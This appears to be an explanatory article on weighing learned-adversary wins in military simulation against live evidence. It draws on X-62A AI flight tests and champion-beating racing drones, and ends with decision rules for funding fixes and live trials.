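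Defense News counts 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* instead puts all 21 flights before the dogfights. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an Air Force account, adds that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the flights did not all test the same software. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

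According to Defense News, the agents that beat human pilots in simulation had no training in combat safety rules or in how to avoid damaging the jet. The developers added such limits before the live flights.

The two jets flew nose to nose and came as close as 2,000 feet. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, 84% of the damage in a complete head-on gun pass occurred inside that distance, so the live flights could not show whether the most damaging part of the attack would work.

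The F-16 also sent its own position and movements to the X-62A. The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies* explains that both aircraft carried pods that exchanged this information by data link. Hefron said the data were noisier than in a simulator, but a real enemy would not send them. Colonel James Valpiani, who then led the Test Pilot School, said that even with such good information the team saw "many deviations, many differences from the simulation environments". He did not say what the differences were or which side they favoured.

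Officials have not released the score, and Valpiani cited national security as the reason. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the agents' simulated win rate with their live one, and that comparison would be the most useful result for judging how far to trust a learned opponent.

### Missile evasion and real sensors, 2025 and 2026

Have Remy, a later project on the same jet, produced the kind of odd manoeuvre that testers argue about. In 2025, Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin engineers trained agents to evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that they started with dozens of agents in simplified, randomised simulations, moved the best ones up through more detailed simulators, and flew at least five on the real jet against a simulated missile.

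The agents usually rolled and pulled the jet much as a pilot would. But in one case an agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which left the crew floating in their seats. A reviewer who saw this only in simulation might have blamed the flight model. The flight showed that a real jet can perform this maneuver, but not that the maneuver would defeat a real missile, because a computer model calculated whether the missile hit.

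Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI* (2026) describes more than 100 test points, after which engineers replayed flight data in simulation and revised the software within hours. The students also developed ways to measure how closely the flights matched the simulation, but the article gives no figures. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports that engineers could recreate the agents' real behaviour in simulation. Predicting that behaviour before the flight would be stronger evidence that the simulation is accurate, because engineers who already know what happened can adjust a simulator until its output matches the flight data.

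In April 2026, an AI agent steered the X-62A to intercept another aircraft using live data from an infrared pod, in a project called Have Heat (Kohler, 2026, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet in eight flights but does not give the number of attempts. The AI locked on to the targets itself, which people had done in the earlier dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

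Search had complained in 2025 that the X-62A flew without real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. Have Heat addressed only the lack of real sensors. None of the accounts mentions flares, jamming or an attempt by the T-38 to escape, and The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'* still lists uncooperative enemies among the hurdles. An opponent is also easier to sense in an intercept than in a close dogfight, where it may be behind the aircraft and outside the view of a forward-looking sensor.

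The Air Force expects to finish installing a new radar on the X-62A by the end of 2026 and to resume more elaborate test flights in early 2027. DARPA also plans to fly several AI-controlled aircraft together, using its converted F-16s.

### Drones that beat human champions

Drone racing offers much better public evidence that a policy trained in simulation can beat people in reality. Human pilots steer small drones through square gates at speeds that can exceed 100 km/h, using video from an onboard camera. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced a drone called Swift against three human champions who had practised on the track for a week. Swift won 5 of 9 races against the first, 4 of 7 against the second and 6 of 9 against the third. It also set the fastest race time by half a second.

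Because simulation alone was not enough, Kaufmann and colleagues first flew a policy on the real track while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. They used these recordings to model the simulator's errors in how the drone flew and in how it estimated its own position. They then added both error models to the simulator and trained the policy further. Swift also had some advantages over the pilots, including a reaction time of 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 milliseconds for an expert.

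A later race, held in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, did not use the motion-capture system because the organisers banned outside positioning aids. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that competed there with one camera and onboard motion sensors. It beat three human world champions in a knockout. Its best time in those heats was 16.59 seconds, and the best human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds. None of the three champions recorded a finishing time in the heat against the drone, and the drone recorded none in the final, so reliability mattered as well as speed.

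Bahnam and colleagues trained the policies with most physical parameters varying by 40% or more. On the fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes differed from the simulator's basic model by more than 30%, but the drone stayed stable.

The simulator predicted completion times well, but it predicted crashes less well because it did not accurately model errors in the drone's vision-based position estimates. One policy also crashed in two of its seven real flights after hard turns overloaded the accelerometer. A combat simulator could likewise predict correctly how fast Red's drones arrive but not how many get there, and Red's win rate depends on both.

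Racing teams have several advantages that military testers lack. They can fly the real drone repeatedly, a crash costs little, and the gates have a known shape and don't move. Most importantly, a racing drone can win without responding to its opponent. Swift had no information about its opponent, and four of its ten losses came from collisions with the other drone. In a separate four-drone race, the Abu Dhabi drone flew into another team's drone and came third.

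These races are good evidence that a learned manoeuvre can work on a real vehicle flown close to its limits, but weak evidence about tactics that depend on how Blue reacts, such as drawing Blue's aircraft away from the target. To test those tactics, testers need a live Blue that can see Red and respond.

### Reporting a win that nobody can settle

Many wins will remain in dispute because a test is too expensive or dangerous, or because the enemy's equipment is unavailable. A report should then describe the tactic, list the assumptions it depends on, give the evidence for each, and show Red's results with and without the tactic.

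Suppose a learned Red flies ten drones along a valley at a height of 30 metres and destroys a Blue air-defence vehicle in 70% of battles, while a scripted Red does so in 25%. The report might contain this table, in which all the numbers are invented.

| Assumption | Evidence | Red's win rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| The drones can hold 30 m at full speed | A surrogate did so in 18 of 20 runs | 61% |
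| Blue's radar can't pick them out beyond 2 km | Two live runs in one valley | 33% |
| Red knows Blue's position to within 100 m | Intelligence analysts disagree | 44% |
| Red accepts losing most of its drones | Seen in one foreign exercise | 58% |

Each figure in the last column should come from new Reds trained without the corresponding assumption, not from the old policy. The report should also give the result with all four assumptions removed, because Red may have another way to win when only one is removed.

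The table shows that most of the dispute concerns Blue's radar, where the evidence is thin. The drones' ability to fly low is well supported and makes less difference to the outcome. A commander could be given the main finding this way: "Red wins about 70% of simulated battles if the radar can't see low drones beyond 2 km, and about 33% if it can. Two live runs support the first figure." Averaging the two rates would give about 52%, which describes neither case.

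US accreditation rules require testers to report the simulation's limitations. Testers should also keep the trained policy, the simulator version and the random seeds, so that another team can rerun the battles when better radar data are available. Until then, they should report the win as unresolved. If they list it as a simulator artefact only because they lack proof, later readers will assume that someone disproved it.

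### When a fix is worth its cost

Engineers may have to decide whether to change Blue before anyone settles the question. Let p be the probability that the tactic is real, L the loss to expect if it is real and Blue stays the same, and C the cost of a fix. The fix is worthwhile when

pL > C,

or when p is greater than C/L. If the fix costs $4 million and the expected loss is $60 million, the threshold is 4/60, or about 7%.

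L has to allow for the chance that no enemy ever uses the tactic. If an attack would cost Blue $300 million and there is a 20% chance that an enemy able to make it would do so, L is $60 million.

The rule can justify fixing a weakness that probably does not exist. At p = 10%, the fix costs $4 million and avoids an expected loss of $6 million, even though nine out of ten such fixes would address a weakness that isn't there. A tactic can also exceed the threshold when it depends on several doubtful assumptions, which reviewers often treat as a reason to dismiss it. For example, three independent assumptions with a 50% chance each have a 12.5% chance of all being true, which is above the threshold.

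The simple rule assumes that the fix removes the whole loss and does no harm. In practice, changing Blue to counter one tactic can make it worse against others. If the fix prevents a fraction f of the loss and costs S in lost performance elsewhere, the condition becomes

pfL > C + S.

With f at one half and S at $2 million, the threshold rises from about 7% to 20%. Engineers can estimate S by testing the changed Blue against opponents that don't use the disputed tactic.

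Nobody will know p precisely, but a range may be enough. If the estimates run from 10% to 40%, the simple rule favours the fix at every value in that range. If they run from 2% to 20%, the decision depends on which estimate is right, so more evidence could be valuable. People who did not build Blue or train Red should make these estimates, because the builders and trainers have a stake in the answer.

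The rule works badly when the possible loss is enormous. If L were $4 billion, the threshold for the same fix would be 0.1%, and experts cannot reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance. Under the rule, the programme would then fix almost anything Red found. A programme that can afford only ten fixes has to rank its suspicious wins, for example by the expected loss each fix would prevent per dollar. Before ranking them, it should group wins that rely on the same weakness, since one repair may deal with them all. Some losses, such as deaths or a lost war, are also hard to put in dollars, and whoever sets L should explain how they did it.

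### Choosing which tactics to fly

The same numbers show how much a live test is worth. Without a test, the team either accepts an expected loss of pL or pays C for the fix, whichever is less. A perfect test would let it pay for the fix only when the tactic is real, at an average cost of pC. The test is therefore worth at most

min(pL, C) − pC.

With the same $4 million fix and $60 million loss, this gives the following values.

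| Probability that the tactic is real | Most that a test is worth |
|---|---|
| 1% | $0.56 million |
| 5% | $2.8 million |
| 7% | $3.7 million |
| 30% | $2.8 million |
| 90% | $0.4 million |

A test is most valuable when p is close to the threshold, because the decision could then go either way. A tactic that experts give a 5% chance is worth as much test money here as one they give 30%. A team that flight-tests only the tactics its experts find believable would spend much of its budget on less valuable tests.

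Live trials are imperfect, and some can't change the decision. Suppose a trial succeeds for 80% of real tactics and, because the surrogate is too good, for 10% of false ones. If p starts at 20%, a failed trial lowers it to about 5%, which is below the threshold, so the team can skip the fix. The trial is worth about $0.6 million in that case. If p starts at 30%, a failed trial lowers it only to about 9%, which is above the threshold. The team would make the fix whatever the result, so the trial is worth nothing for this decision.

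The team can often test a tactic's main assumption without flying the whole battle. In the valley example, it could fly one surrogate drone past Blue's real radar, in several valleys and at several heights, and measure how far away the drone is when the radar first detects it. This would cost far less than flying a ten-drone attack, and the results would help the team judge every other Red tactic that relies on low flying. The team should decide beforehand which detection distance would change its mind. It should also check that the test site's safety rules permit flight at 30 metres, because a trial at 150 metres would not settle the dispute.
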